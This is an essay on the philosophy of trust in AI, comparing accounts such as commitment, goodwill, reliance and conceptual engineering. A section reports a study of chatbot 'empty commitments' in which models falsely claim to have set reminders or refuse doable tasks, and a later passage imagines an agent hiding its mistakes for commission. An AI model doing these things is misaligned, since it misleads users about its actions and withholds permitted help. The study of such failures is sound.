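In *Trust Theory* (2010), Castelfranchi and Falcone say they aim for a single general theory of trust, covering both people and machines. They divide trust into an attitude towards the other party, a decision to rely on it, and the act itself. The attitude can come in degrees, but the truster must finally either rely on the other party or not.

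The attitude consists of a goal and a set of beliefs. The truster must believe that the other party is competent and will do the task. If the other party has a mind, the belief that it will do the task must be supported by beliefs that it is willing and will persist. The truster must also believe that depending on this party is necessary, or at least better, and that doing so will achieve the goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *A Belief-Based Model of Trust*, distinguish beliefs about the party itself from beliefs about outside conditions, such as whether the booking site is working.

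Castelfranchi and Falcone deny that trust is just an estimate of the odds, because the same odds can call for different precautions. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 95% chance that a friend is able to make the booking, a 90% chance that the friend will get round to it, and a 98% chance that the site will work. If these are independent, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%, which is below the traveller's break-even chance of 87%. A reminder that raises the second figure to 96% would bring the chance of success to about 89%, which is enough. Now suppose that a script also has an 84% chance of success, but only because it misreads some dates. A reminder would not help, and someone would have to fix the code.

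On this theory, trust can have a core that applies to any trusted party, with additions for parties that have minds. In *Trust: Perspectives in Cognitive Science* (2020), Castelfranchi and Falcone say explicitly that people can trust instruments and technologies. Their earlier *Social Trust* (2001) describes a stronger form of trust, in which the truster also believes that the other party is benevolent or intends to adopt the truster's goals. This resembles Baier's goodwill account, but here goodwill is an addition to trust rather than what defines it.

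It isn't clear that the additions change the nature of trust. The traveller arguably has the same two beliefs about the friend and the script, that each can make the booking and that each will. The friend's willingness would then be only a *reason* to think that the friend will do it, just as successful test runs are a reason to think that the script will. On this reading, trust is one relation that draws on different evidence. To show that willingness changes the relation itself, one would have to show that it explains something besides the traveller's prediction, and grievance is the obvious candidate. But a grievance seems to require the belief that the friend *ought* to make the booking, not just that the friend is willing to. A neighbour who is willing to lend the traveller a suitcase may later decide against it without wronging anyone.

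### Control and the lack of it

In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante (2010) starts from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and asks how far it applies to networks of people and programs. Durante distinguishes four pairings: a human trusting a human, a human trusting an artificial agent, an artificial agent trusting a human, and one artificial agent trusting another. Durante argues that the norms of trust vary with the pairing and the setting, since people sometimes secure cooperation through contracts or technical safeguards instead of trust. These claims are compatible with trust being the same relation in all four pairings.

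In Durante's account of what the pairings share, trust is primarily a relation between two states that the truster holds together, control and lack of control. Trust is usually described instead as a relation between two parties. By "control" Durante means having relevant and reliable, though incomplete, information on which to base a decision, not having power over the other party. The truster can assess part of the situation, such as the other party's record, and perhaps give it a number between 0 and 1. But the other party may still act in a way that no such assessment captures.

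Durante's example is a mother who is unsure whether to give her daughter a task. She judges that her daughter may not manage it, but her affection makes her want to let her daughter try. Judgement comes in degrees but, according to Durante, affection does not, so the mother can't simply weigh one against the other. If she entrusts the task to her daughter, she keeps her doubts and postpones her final judgement until she sees what happens.

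This account has the advantage of not requiring either party to be human. A program can also act on partial information about a seller. But the account seems too broad. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain also acts on incomplete information about something they can't control, but they don't trust the rain. Durante could reply that trust requires another *agent*, whose behaviour can bring something new. That would exclude the rain, but it would also make trust depend on the nature of the parties again, which the account was meant to avoid.

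The account also excludes too much, because Durante holds that full predictability would turn trust into mere reliance. Suppose that over 30 years the traveller becomes certain that a friend will never reveal a secret. By Durante's definition, the traveller has stopped trusting the friend, though most people would say the traveller now trusts the friend more than ever. Trust seems to require that the friend *could* reveal the secret, but not that the traveller doubts the friend.

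Durante tries to show that the theory's beliefs apply to software by matching them with features that computer scientists attribute to autonomous programs. Some of the matches are good, since a program can, for example, persist with a task after an interruption. But the "benevolence" among these features is a program's tendency to do whatever the task requires without being diverted by outside stimuli. This is a kind of steadiness that a hired assassin could have, and it has little to do with caring about the person who set the task.

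Similarly, Durante suggests that a trusted third party could make up for a program's inability to repent by keeping a public record of its failures. Such a record would warn other users, as a public apology does. But unlike a list of failures, an apology also acknowledges the person who was wronged. Whether trust is the same relation in all four pairings depends partly on whether that acknowledgment is part of trust or just often accompanies it.

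### Trust without a particular target

Someone walking through a familiar neighbourhood may trust the people there without having thought about any of them. Buechner and Tavani call this "diffuse, default trust", developing an idea of Margaret Urban Walker's. People spend much of their lives in zones where they comfortably assume that things will work and that others will behave tolerably. They may notice this trust only when something goes wrong, and may then resent how the place is run rather than any individual. If a zone includes artificial agents, as a bank or an airport does, this trust can extend to them too.

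Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, uses this model to argue that people can have trust relationships with artificial agents. He distinguishes four levels of trust, which reflect how autonomous the agent is, how much risk the human takes, and whether the two interact directly. These are mostly differences of degree. A traveller who lets a program suggest flights and later lets it pay for them takes more risk and gives the program more freedom, but this alone does not show that the kind of trust has changed.

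Carr raises three objections to default trust. The first is that many people live with crime, prejudice or poverty, so distrust may be their default. The second is that a default needs no justification, yet Buechner and Tavani justify default trust by pointing out that the zone is safe. The third is that an expectation about what others *should* do can't arise involuntarily and without thought.

The objection about danger convincingly limits how common default trust is, but the other two objections are weaker. Courts presume defendants innocent without asking for evidence each time, yet people can still give reasons for the presumption. People also have many expectations about what others should do that they never chose. A passenger who has never thought about whether strangers may go through her bag will still be indignant if one does.

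Carr's own theory keeps the three-place form and sorts trust by how it comes about rather than by who is trusted. Trust can come from communication, as when a friend agrees to look after a house; from a shared practice, as when drivers trust oncoming cars to stay in their lane; or from the context in which a person lives. Carr illustrates the last of these with Sally, an astronaut on the International Space Station, who trusts engineers she will never meet, including some who may be dead. She trusts some people and systems directly, and her trust extends along chains of cause and dependence to whatever they need to work. It doesn't extend to her toothbrush if nothing she trusts depends on it.

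The classification is useful because it doesn't tie each kind of trust to one kind of party. People can trust another person, an organisation or a machine through a practice, and through communication if the organisation or machine can use language. But context-based trust does not seem to meet Carr's own definition, on which the truster decides to expect something of the other party because they believe it is trustworthy. Sally has made no decision and has no beliefs about an engineer who designed a valve before she was born. Either her trust in the engineer is a different relation from her trust in her crewmates, or she trusts only the station's air supply and depends on the engineer without trusting them.

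Who the parties are matters more to what Carr calls the *forms* of trust. In reciprocal trust, each party trusts the other with something different, as when a mechanic trusts a teacher to help his daughter with fractions and the teacher trusts him to fix her car. In symmetrical trust, they trust each other with the same thing, as when two parents trust each other to raise their child wisely. In mutual trust, several people trust the same party, as passengers trust a flight crew. In common trust, each party trusts the other *to trust them*. Carr imagines a recovering alcoholic who offers to pick up a bottle of wine that his wife is giving to a friend. He trusts her to trust him not to drink it.

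People can enter all four forms. Two people can share mutual trust in a self-driving car, but the car can't trust either of them back. This difference between the friend and the script can affect how trust grows. For example, two business partners may each trust the other only while the other does the same. But the difference doesn't show that the traveller's own attitude differs in the two cases. People can admire someone who has never heard of them, and their attitude is still admiration.

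### Choosing a concept

The philosopher Juri Viehoff treats the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, which asks which concept would be best to use, not only what people already mean. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. For trust, Viehoff compares a narrow concept, which applies only to parties with advanced capacities such as making commitments, with a broad one that also covers tools and programs. A good concept should separate trust from reliance, explain behaviour, track people's emotional responses and account for distrust.

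Viehoff doubts that the two concepts each describe a kind of trust, because they classify the same cases in opposite ways. If trusting means no longer questioning, Kant's neighbours trusted him to appear on time, but if it means relying on a commitment, they didn't. Someone who relies on a colleague's commitment while checking the colleague's work may trust in the second sense but not in the first. The two concepts therefore can't both define a single distinction between trust and reliance, but they could mark two different distinctions, provided that people said which one they meant.

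The table scores each concept on the four criteria.

| Criterion | Narrow concept | Broad concept | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating trust from reliance | Trust adds an expectation of goodwill, commitment or responsiveness | Trust adds an unquestioning attitude | Narrow for people, broad for tools |
| Explaining behaviour | People often respond to being trusted, which encourages cooperation | People can do more when they stop checking what they depend on | Even, since they explain different things |
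| Tracking emotions | Explains betrayal and resentment, and who deserves them | Explains the shock of an unexpected failure | Narrow |
| Accounting for distrust | Distrust is doubt that someone will meet a commitment | Distrust is a disposition to keep checking | About even for people, broad for tools |

Viehoff finds no clear winner on any criterion, but the broad concept seems to do worse on emotions. Viehoff points out that not every failure of trust between people feels like betrayal. A teacher whose student misses an appointment is only slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow breaks during a concert may be horrified. Viehoff concludes that the essential element is surprise at a sudden reversal. But surprise does not explain why the teacher would accept an apology from the student while the violinist wants nothing from the bow. It also fails when the truster half expected to be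 let down. Parents who lend a teenager the car despite their doubts may not be surprised when the teenager abuses their trust, but they still have a complaint.

The broad concept is better suited to describing distrust of devices. On Hawley's account, a walker who tests every step on the ice does not distrust it, because ice has no commitments. The walker merely declines to rely on it, or relies on it nervously. With the broad concept, we can use "distrust" to distinguish someone who is wary of the ice from someone who simply has no reason to cross it, a useful distinction for which the narrow concept gives us no word.

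Viehoff has so far assumed that everyone uses the same concept of trust and understands it. But people may apply a word more broadly than their own explanation of it allows. Viehoff borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, whose children's school thought of "parents" as biological parents but in practice used the word for whoever looked after a child. Similarly, people may say they trust a device while thinking of trust as something that creates obligations. They could either stop applying the word to devices or change what they mean by it. Viehoff thinks restricting the word has an underrated drawback, because people who can't properly trust a technology can't properly distrust it either, and distrust can express a stronger criticism than a decision not to use something.

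This is a good argument about how to use the word "trust", but it can't settle whether trust is one relation. Pluto didn't change when astronomers changed their definition of "planet". Likewise, whether we call both the traveller's attitude to the friend and the attitude to the script "trust", or only the first, doesn't affect whether they differ in kind or what they share.

### What would favour each answer

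The simplest answer is that trust is one relation and the parties only supply its inputs, such as a track record and the harm a failure would do. Gambetta's probabilities and Taddeo's threshold both work this way. This answer would gain support if people checked a friend and an equally reliable script equally often and reacted the same way when either failed. Different reactions alone would not refute it, because a mistake can be better evidence about one party than another. A friend who books the wrong month once may just have been tired, while a script with the same fault will repeat it. But if the traveller demands an apology only from the friend, even when both mistakes give the same reason to expect future errors, a difference in evidence can't explain why.

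Another answer is that all trust has a common core, with additions that only some parties allow. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory fits this pattern, and so does the class model if its principles are improved. One could test this answer by removing an addition and seeing what remains. Suppose the traveller has stopped checking Robin's bookings and then discovers that Robin is a program. If the traveller still feels no need to check but no longer thinks that Robin could owe anyone an apology, the core has survived without the addition. If the traveller stops trusting Robin altogether, even though Robin's record is still just as good, the expectation of an apology was probably not just an addition.

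"Trust" may also be one word for several separate relations, which could still be more closely related than a river bank and a bank that lends money. The best evidence would be that each can occur without the others and that different things repair them. Kant's neighbours never questioned his walk, but they didn't think he owed it to them. Nguyen's car crash ended an unquestioning attitude without changing any belief about other drivers' goodwill. Repeated safe falls can restore a climber's confidence in a rope, whereas someone betrayed by a partner may need an apology as well as a good record.

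These cases show that trust between people has at least two parts: not questioning whether the other party will come through, and expecting them to do what they owe. They don't yet show that the parts are separate relations. Nguyen seems to have lost some trust in other drivers, which suggests that not questioning them had been part of trusting them. Kelsall's regulator, which tightly controls organisations it trusts, looks like a counterexample, but the regulator may be checking only because the rules require it to. It could still be *disposed* not to question two of the three organisations. On this view, the core of trust is a disposition not to question, and the expectation that someone will do what they owe is an addition that makes sense only for parties who can owe things.

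Parents who lend the car to a teenager they doubt are the harder case for a common core. They expect good behavior in the sense that the teenager owes it to them, but they have not stopped asking whether it will happen. If McGeer is right that this is an especially substantial kind of trust, then trust can exist without the supposed core, and the case for separate relations is much stronger. If Hieronymi and Kelsall are right that the parents do not yet fully trust the teenager, the example does not count against a common core.

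## Can an AI agent be trusted, or only relied on?

If the core of trust is no longer questioning the other party, people can trust software at least in part. Many philosophers would reply that this part is not trust at all. They think it is a category error to speak of trusting an AI system, like asking what colour a number is. Their argument has three steps:

1. To trust a party, and not only rely on it, is to count on its goodwill, its commitment or its being answerable for what it does.
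2. AI systems have no goodwill, can't make commitments and can't answer for what they do.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them.

Those who disagree deny either that trust always requires one of these things or that AI systems lack them all.

### The case for mere reliance

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted. When people trust each other, Ryan says, the truster is confident in the other person, thinks them competent, is vulnerable to them, could be betrayed by them, and expects them to act from goodwill or a commitment to the relationship. AI can meet the first three conditions, since a self-driving car can inspire confidence, drive competently and injure its passengers. But it can't betray anyone or have the right motive. A broken lift or a dog that tears up the couch can likewise disappoint people without betraying them.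 Accounts of trust like Gambetta's, which don't require a particular motive, would allow trust in AI, but Ryan concludes that they describe reliance instead.

Ryan argues that AI lacks goodwill because goodwill involves being moved by the fact that someone is counting on you, and nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. Ryan also denies that AI is answerable, which involves being an appropriate target of blame. Some writers think that nobody is responsible for what learning machines do, because nobody controls them well enough. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car maker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. That seems right, but it only shows that the maker is responsible. It doesn't show that the car isn't, since a travel agency is responsible for its clerk's mistakes and the clerk can be responsible too.

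Other versions rest on a single requirement. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that the kind of trust scientists place in each other is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions, which AI applications can't. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) quote this remark in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* before defending the idea. Metzinger's reason is too broad, since it would also rule out trust in a travel agency or a court.

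Ryan says both that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted and that people who trust it have misplaced their trust. But misplaced trust is still trust, and Tallant's child really did trust her blackboard. Ryan's argument therefore better supports the conclusion that trust in AI is always a mistake than the stronger conclusion that nobody trusts AI. Zanotti and colleagues point out that if trust in AI is a category error, no AI system can be *un*trustworthy either. An agent that leaked the traveller's card number would then be unsafe but not untrustworthy.

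The argument also depends on AI systems lacking whatever trust requires, and a reason to think they fail one account's requirements may not apply to another's. Their lack of feelings is a reason to doubt that they can have goodwill, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can meet the requirements of Hawley's account, which sets no condition on motives.

Ryan's example of an unfair accusation of betrayal shows how hard it is to isolate the relevant difference between robots and humans. Tavani imagines telling a robot chauffeur to run a red light because his wife has to get to hospital. The robot refuses and Tavani feels let down, but he accepts that it did not betray him, because its software left it no choice. Yet a human chauffeur who refused might not have betrayed him either. To test whether the robot's lack of freedom matters, we would need a case in which a human would clearly have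 done wrong.

Finally, Ryan restricted the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and set aside systems that can handle unfamiliar tasks without human help. General-purpose agents can now do some of this. Ryan's remark that a machine's emotional reactions are pre-defined and programmed also describes language models poorly, because nobody writes their replies in advance. This doesn't show that they care about anyone, but the argument that they can only be relied on needs reasons other than their being simple programs.

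### A contract in place of a motive

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adapts Hawley's commitment account to software. On this view, a user trusts an AI system if the user accepts being vulnerable to it and believes that it will keep to some contract. The contract can cover any useful behaviour, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of customers, and anyone who discusses trust in the system must state what the contract is. Trusting a system in general means trusting it to keep many contracts, each of which calls for different evidence.

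They illustrate this with a hypothetical program that predicts whether airfares will rise or fall. It is right about 90% of domestic flights and 10% of foreign ones, and it gets equal numbers of each, so it is right half the time overall. Someone who knows only this average should ignore the program, but someone who knows the pattern can follow its advice on domestic flights and do the opposite on foreign ones. Trusting the program to be correct therefore means believing that one can tell when it will be right, rather than thinking well of its average.

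The traveller's contract with an AI agent might allow the agent to spend up to $400, require it to ask before changing the dates and forbid it to join any loyalty scheme. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust in this sense does not require the agent to have goodwill or any other motive. They still include an obligation, but place it on the developer.

This makes the reply less effective against Ryan. For Hawley, to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment of their own. If the agent joins a loyalty scheme, it has departed from the contract, but only the developer has failed to meet an obligation. Ryan explicitly allows trust in developers, and could describe the traveller as trusting the developer and relying on the agent. If the traveller typed in the rules and no developer committed to the agent following them, then nobody has made a commitment, and the rules are only a specification.

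Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, instead argue that the obligations can belong to the system. They treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive an AI system's obligations from its function. A program for diagnosing cancer ought to detect cancers, and is trustworthy if it is disposed to do so. But this "ought" resembles the sense in which a ladder ought to hold a person's weight, and nobody has a complaint against a ladder that breaks. If nobody ever has a complaint against a system that fails to meet its obligations, they look more like standards for working properly than obligations.

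### Trust from living with a machine

Mark Coeckelbergh denies that the trusted party must really have the features that the argument demands. He starts with the social relations people already have, where he thinks trust can grow without anyone choosing it, whereas most accounts start with separate individuals who decide whether to trust one another. In his view, a robot can enter such relations if people experience it as something like a social partner, even if it has no human-like mind. Ryan quotes Coeckelbergh's terms for the result, "virtual trust" and "quasi trust", and replies that it is simply misplaced trust.

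Suppose the traveller has used the same AI agent for three years. It remembers that the traveller likes aisle seats and asks how the last trip went, and the traveller no longer thinks about whether to use it. Coeckelbergh's account describes this better than an account in which the traveller weighs the evidence and then decides. Coeckelbergh could add that the traveller has never directly observed a friend's goodwill either, only the friend's behaviour.

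However, a friend's behaviour is evidence of whether the friend cares, which is why the traveller could discover that the friend had been pretending all along. If caring were only a matter of seeming to care, there would be no pretence to discover. Coeckelbergh therefore explains well how people come to trust an agent, but gives no reason to think that the agent merits their trust.

### A separate notion for AI

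Zanotti and colleagues accept that current AI systems have no motives, will or moral obligations, but deny that this rules out every kind of trust. Philosophers disagree about both what "trust" means and which relations count as trust, so they can't settle the matter by checking definitions against examples. Zanotti and colleagues suggest asking instead what people need the notion of trustworthy AI for.

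They answer that reliability leaves out too much. A program might detect skin cancer very well in tests but do much worse on dark skin, because its makers had too few pictures of dark skin to train and test it on. It may also be unclear how the program reached a diagnosis and who is responsible for a wrong one. The European guidelines call for fairness, transparency and human oversight as well as technical robustness, and "trustworthy" is a convenient word for a system that has all of these.

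On this view, trust in people and trust in AI are different notions with a common core. Both apply when someone is vulnerable and uncertain, and both require reliability plus something that gives the truster a kind of guarantee. For example, someone climbing an old ladder can't be sure that the colleague holding it won't let go, but the colleague is morally obliged not to let go on purpose. With AI, the guarantee comes from the values and constraints people have built into the system.

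These are guarantees in different senses. The colleague *owes* it to the climber to hold on, while a fair and transparent program has two more good properties but owes nobody anything. Poor results on dark skin are also partly a failure of reliability, since the program is unreliable for those patients. Zanotti and colleagues make a good case that regulators should ask for more than accuracy. But calling the result "safe and fair AI" would lose only the suggestion that it resembles a trustworthy person. They mention that people might also use "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor, in which case the phrase would make sense without a second notion of trust.

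### Trust as a property of reliance

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, takes reliance as basic and treats trust as a measurable property of it, rejecting the usual assumption that trust is reliance with something added. In the main example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. He relies on it appropriately if he follows its correct answers and overrules its wrong ones. Bob does this as well as his colleagues, but he trusts the system less than they do. He keeps rereading its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface.

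Like Taddeo, Ferrario measures trust partly by how little the truster monitors the other party. But Ferrario also counts the truster's confidence, so Bob can come to trust the system more even if hospital rules still make him check it. This helps with the shopper who has to keep using the shop with the poisoned food. The shopper supervises nobody there, but needn't count as highly trusting because they have so little confidence in the shop.

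Ferrario holds that there is some trust wherever there is reliance, so nobody could rely on an AI system without trusting it to some degree. This contradicts the first step of the category-error argument. It also means that Kant's neighbours trusted him to take his walk, and that the blackmailer trusts the victim to some degree. Suppose Bob's colleague and the program both ignore a scan. Bob may have monitored them equally little and had equal confidence in them, but only the colleague owes an explanation, and Ferrario's measure doesn't record that difference.

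Ferrario doesn't expect everyone to accept the proposal, and recommends it mainly because researchers can test it. For studying how doctors use software, it seems more practical than asking them whether they feel betrayed. Ferrario also argues that because philosophers haven't agreed on what trust between people is, anyone who applies a particular account of it to machines has to justify that choice. This point is harder for Ryan to answer. Ryan's justification is that only trust can be betrayed, so the dispute still depends on whether anyone could justifiably hold a grievance against an AI system.

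### Systems that nobody can explain

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that even experts can't fully explain how they reach their results. Some philosophers think this alone makes trust in them inappropriate. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that some kinds of trust plausibly do require explanations, but that those kinds are not appropriate for AI, and the kinds that are appropriate don't require explanations. Ning Fan replies that opacity does disqualify these systems as objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Robertson reports Baron as claiming that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, such as its good record in similar cases.

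The difficult part is deciding which past cases are similar to the new one. Suppose an agent that nobody can explain got 1,980 of 2,000 bookings right, or 99%. It got 1,898 of 1,900 domestic bookings right, but only 82 of 100 foreign ones. A traveller going abroad should use the 82% figure, which is below the break-even chance of 87%. An explanation of how the agent works might have revealed this weakness, but sorting its record by destination would have revealed it too. An explanation is one source of evidence about when a system will fail, but not an essential one.

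Between people, giving an explanation is also part of answering for what one did. If a friend books June when the traveller asked for May, the traveller wants to know why, partly to predict the friend's next mistake but also to hear the friend answer for this one. Opacity is a serious obstacle to trust that depends on such answers. But making a system transparent wouldn't remove the obstacle, because a diagram of how the program chose June would explain the mistake without the program answering for it.

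Scientists have had a similar dispute over evidence. Koskinen argues that researchers who depend on an opaque system rely on it blindly, which conflicts with the idea that science is based on trust between people who can take responsibility. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample, arguing that nobody needs to trust it because tests have established how reliable it is. On this view, AI systems can only be relied on, but science loses nothing as a result.

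### Promises that an agent can't keep

If trust is reliance on a commitment, it matters whether an AI agent can do what it says it will. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes may still say that it will send a reminder tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to do something later that nothing in the agent's set-up can carry out. The researchers could detect one from a single reply and a description of the agent's tools, without waiting to see whether the promise was broken, as we must with an ordinary promise.

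They also counted two related failures in their experiment. In a false claim, the agent says it has set a reminder when it hasn't. In an unanchored promise, the agent promises to remind the user but never uses its reminder tool.

The researchers used 293 requests that invite a promise. Of these, 93 asked for a reminder or follow-up. The rest were split into four groups of 50, which asked the agent to watch for an event, arrange for someone to get in touch, deliver something later, or remember a fact for next time. The researchers tried each request in five set-ups: one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three that each added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. In half the runs, the instructions also stated what the agent could do after its reply. The agent was a general assistant in half the runs and a utility company's support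 agent in the rest.

Four fairly small models, whose weights anyone can download, gave 23,440 replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, gave another 5,860. The table shows results for the general assistant, rounded to whole percentages. The last column is the share of requests the agent could have carried out with the scheduler but refused.

| Model | Failures: no tools, limits not stated | Failures: no tools, limits stated | Failures: scheduler, limits not stated | Needless refusals: scheduler, limits not stated |
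|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 21% | 17% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 25% | 19% | 3% |
| Four small models together | 46% | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

When they had no tools and weren't told their limits, the small models made empty commitments in 37.2% of replies and false claims in another 8.7%. They did worst when users asked them to remember something, failing 82% of the time across both roles. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims. With no tools, it usually said it couldn't do what the user asked or explained how the user could do it. With a scheduler, it often asked for details before acting, and left 1.2% of its promises unanchored, compared with 7.6% for the small models.

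The 46% figure probably overstates how often small models fail in ordinary use. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and these produced failures 51.7% of the time, again across both roles. The rate was 26.2% for requests based on real voice commands and 12% for those from a customer-support collection. GPT-6.1 Sol, which labelled all the replies, including its own, also sometimes mislabelled an honest refusal or a question as an empty promise. Even after removing every such case, the researchers put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more.

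They also tried three remedies on the small models. Stating the limits cut failures by 20.9 percentage points when there were no tools, but made no difference when there was a scheduler. Instructing the models to use the right tool or admit they couldn't help cut failures by 40.6 points without tools and by 4.4 points with a scheduler, but it also raised needless refusals by 8.8 points with the scheduler. Checking each reply and making the model rewrite the bad ones worked best. It cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where needless refusals rose by only 0.8 points. However, rewriting only stops the model from saying it will set a reminder, and doesn't set one.

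### Defective commitments or none

Tang and colleagues treat an empty commitment as real but defective. They follow John Searle, who holds that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what they promise. They also follow a tradition in computer science that treats a commitment as a social relation in which one party owes another an action under certain conditions and by a certain time. On this view, the chatbot owes the user a reminder once it says it will send one.

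People can make promises they are unable to keep. Suppose a friend promises to drive the traveller to the airport, not knowing that someone has just stolen the car. On finding out, the friend should warn the traveller, apologise and perhaps pay for a taxi. The promise gives the friend reason to do these things, even though the friend can't keep it.

In the chatbot with no tools, the promise changes almost nothing. The chatbot doesn't run again until the user writes, so it can't warn anyone, and in a new conversation it has no record of what it said. It therefore seems to have made no commitment, although its words have the form of one. This isn't quite decisive, because we might still think a person with severe amnesia had made a promise, even if they forgot it at once. But other people can remind that person, who can then set about keeping the promise, whereas a chatbot reminded by the user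 can produce an apology but still can't send a reminder.

By contrast, a business that puts such a chatbot on its website may well have made a commitment if the chatbot tells a customer that someone will call back. Any such commitment is defective if the business has no staff to make the call.

Adding a scheduler lets the agent keep the same promise, with no change to the model. The ability to keep a promise therefore belongs to the whole set-up of model, tools and the software that runs them, and the general claim that AI systems can't make commitments is too sweeping. But people also use alarm clocks for reminders, so setting one doesn't show that the agent has committed itself. If it had, one would expect the promise to affect what it did when something went wrong. For example, it might find another way to reach the user if the reminder failed. The experiment didn't test this. It counted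 a promise as anchored if the agent used a suitable tool, even if it set the reminder for the wrong day.

On Hawley's account, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, for example by not making promises they can't keep. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always avoided making such promises. This is good evidence that people can rely on the model's statements about its own abilities, but it doesn't settle whether they can trust it, because a vending machine that lights up a "sold out" sign also avoids offering what it can't deliver.

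### What memory, lasting goals and accounts would change

Suppose an AI agent keeps a record of its promises, runs overnight and has a bank account. It has promised to get the traveller to a meeting, and at 2 a.m. the airline cancels the flight. The agent finds the promise in its records, books a train and messages the traveller. Unlike with the chatbot and the alarm clock, a promise explains what the agent does when the original plan fails. The objection that AI systems can't make commitments is therefore much weaker against this agent. Its motives don't matter by Hawley's standard. Bennett requires the commitment to motivate the party that makes it, but accepts that a commitment can motivate a company even though the company has no feelings, and it would be odd to demand more of the agent.

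Lasting goals also weaken the objection that an AI system has no stake in its dealings with anyone. An agent whose goal is to keep its customers would come closer to what Hardin's account requires. But that goal could also lead it to hide its mistakes or steer the traveller towards whatever earns a commission. Lasting goals therefore make an agent a better candidate for trust while also giving it ways to be untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues similarly think that imagined machines with consciousness, free will and moral judgement could be trustworthy or untrustworthy. On the commitment account, an agent might be capable of being either without being conscious.

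If the agent had its own financial accounts, it could repair some of the harm it does. If it booked the wrong month, it could refund the $400, admit the error and start checking dates twice, as a travel agency might. But the money has to actually belong to the agent. If its owner tops up the account after every refund, the owner pays for the mistakes.

But if nothing matters to the agent, losing $400 doesn't punish it, and a reproach is only more text for it to process. People who think answerability requires blame that matters to whoever is blamed can still object, however much money the agent has in its account. They would have to explain, though, why their objection doesn't apply equally to companies.

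The objection from goodwill also survives if goodwill requires feeling, because an agent could remember that someone likes aisle seats, and act on it for years, without caring about them. If goodwill requires only a steady policy of looking after a customer's interests, as it might for a firm, some agents could have it without any of these changes. Giving an agent memory and money doesn't settle which of these goodwill requires.

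The operator's control over an agent is an obstacle to trusting it that is missing from the category-error argument. The operator could delete the agent's record of the promise, empty its account or replace its model. A clerk's promise still exists when an employer orders the clerk to break it, and a contract binds a travel agency even after all its staff have left. An agent's promise would need similar protection from its operator. Without that, the traveller can count on the agent's commitment only for as long as the operator chooses to leave it in place.

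## Do people trust machines as they trust people?

Even if an operator can erase an AI agent's promises, users can still treat the agent as having made them. According to the category-error argument, they would be wrong to do so. Everett and colleagues accept that trusting AI may strictly be a conceptual mistake, but their review suggests that people readily do it. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In virtual reality, they adjust their moral judgements to match those of a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans.

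One study in the review comes close to testing the category-error argument on ordinary speakers. Participants thought "I trust the AI" was a sensible thing to say, but rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. If trusting an AI system were a category error, like asking what colour a number is, the sentence about AI should have sounded odd too.

The result counts against the claim that the everyday concept of trust excludes AI. But nobody gives the moon a task, so "I trust the moon" would sound odd even to someone who thinks trust is only reliance. Ropes would be a better comparison, because climbers depend on them and know they have no intentions. If people accept "I trust the rope" as readily as they accept the same sentence about AI, they may mean only that the AI works. The study's participants seem to have meant more, since they also thought AI could have good intentions.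 They may be wrong about that, as Tallant's child was about her blackboard, but the belief would still be part of their attitude.

### Map software and armed drones

When people say they trust a system, they may mean that it works or that it is good. Everett and colleagues describe a model that separates *performance trust*, which concerns whether the system is accurate and reliable, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Sincerity hardly mattered for early automated systems, but when a chatbot states a falsehood, people now accuse it of lying. To have moral trust in a machine, people need only judge it as if it were a moral agent, whether or not it is one.

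How much performance and morality each matter to trust depends on the machine. In a study of 20 AI systems, both were associated with higher overall trust, but performance was the better indicator for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A meta-analysis found that performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI studied, though less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for automated vehicles and general algorithms. Better sensors might make autonomous weapons more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust these weapons, largely because they seem less moral.

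Suppose people rate a system 90 out of 100 for performance and 40 for morality. If performance counts for 80% of their overall trust, as it might with map software, the total is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. If morality counts for 80%, as it might with a drone, the total is 50. The same formula covers both cases, so a change in the weights doesn't show that people have a different kind of attitude to each machine. People also weigh these qualities differently when they judge other people. Parents care more about skill when choosing a surgeon and more about character when choosing a babysitter, and they could say they trust both.

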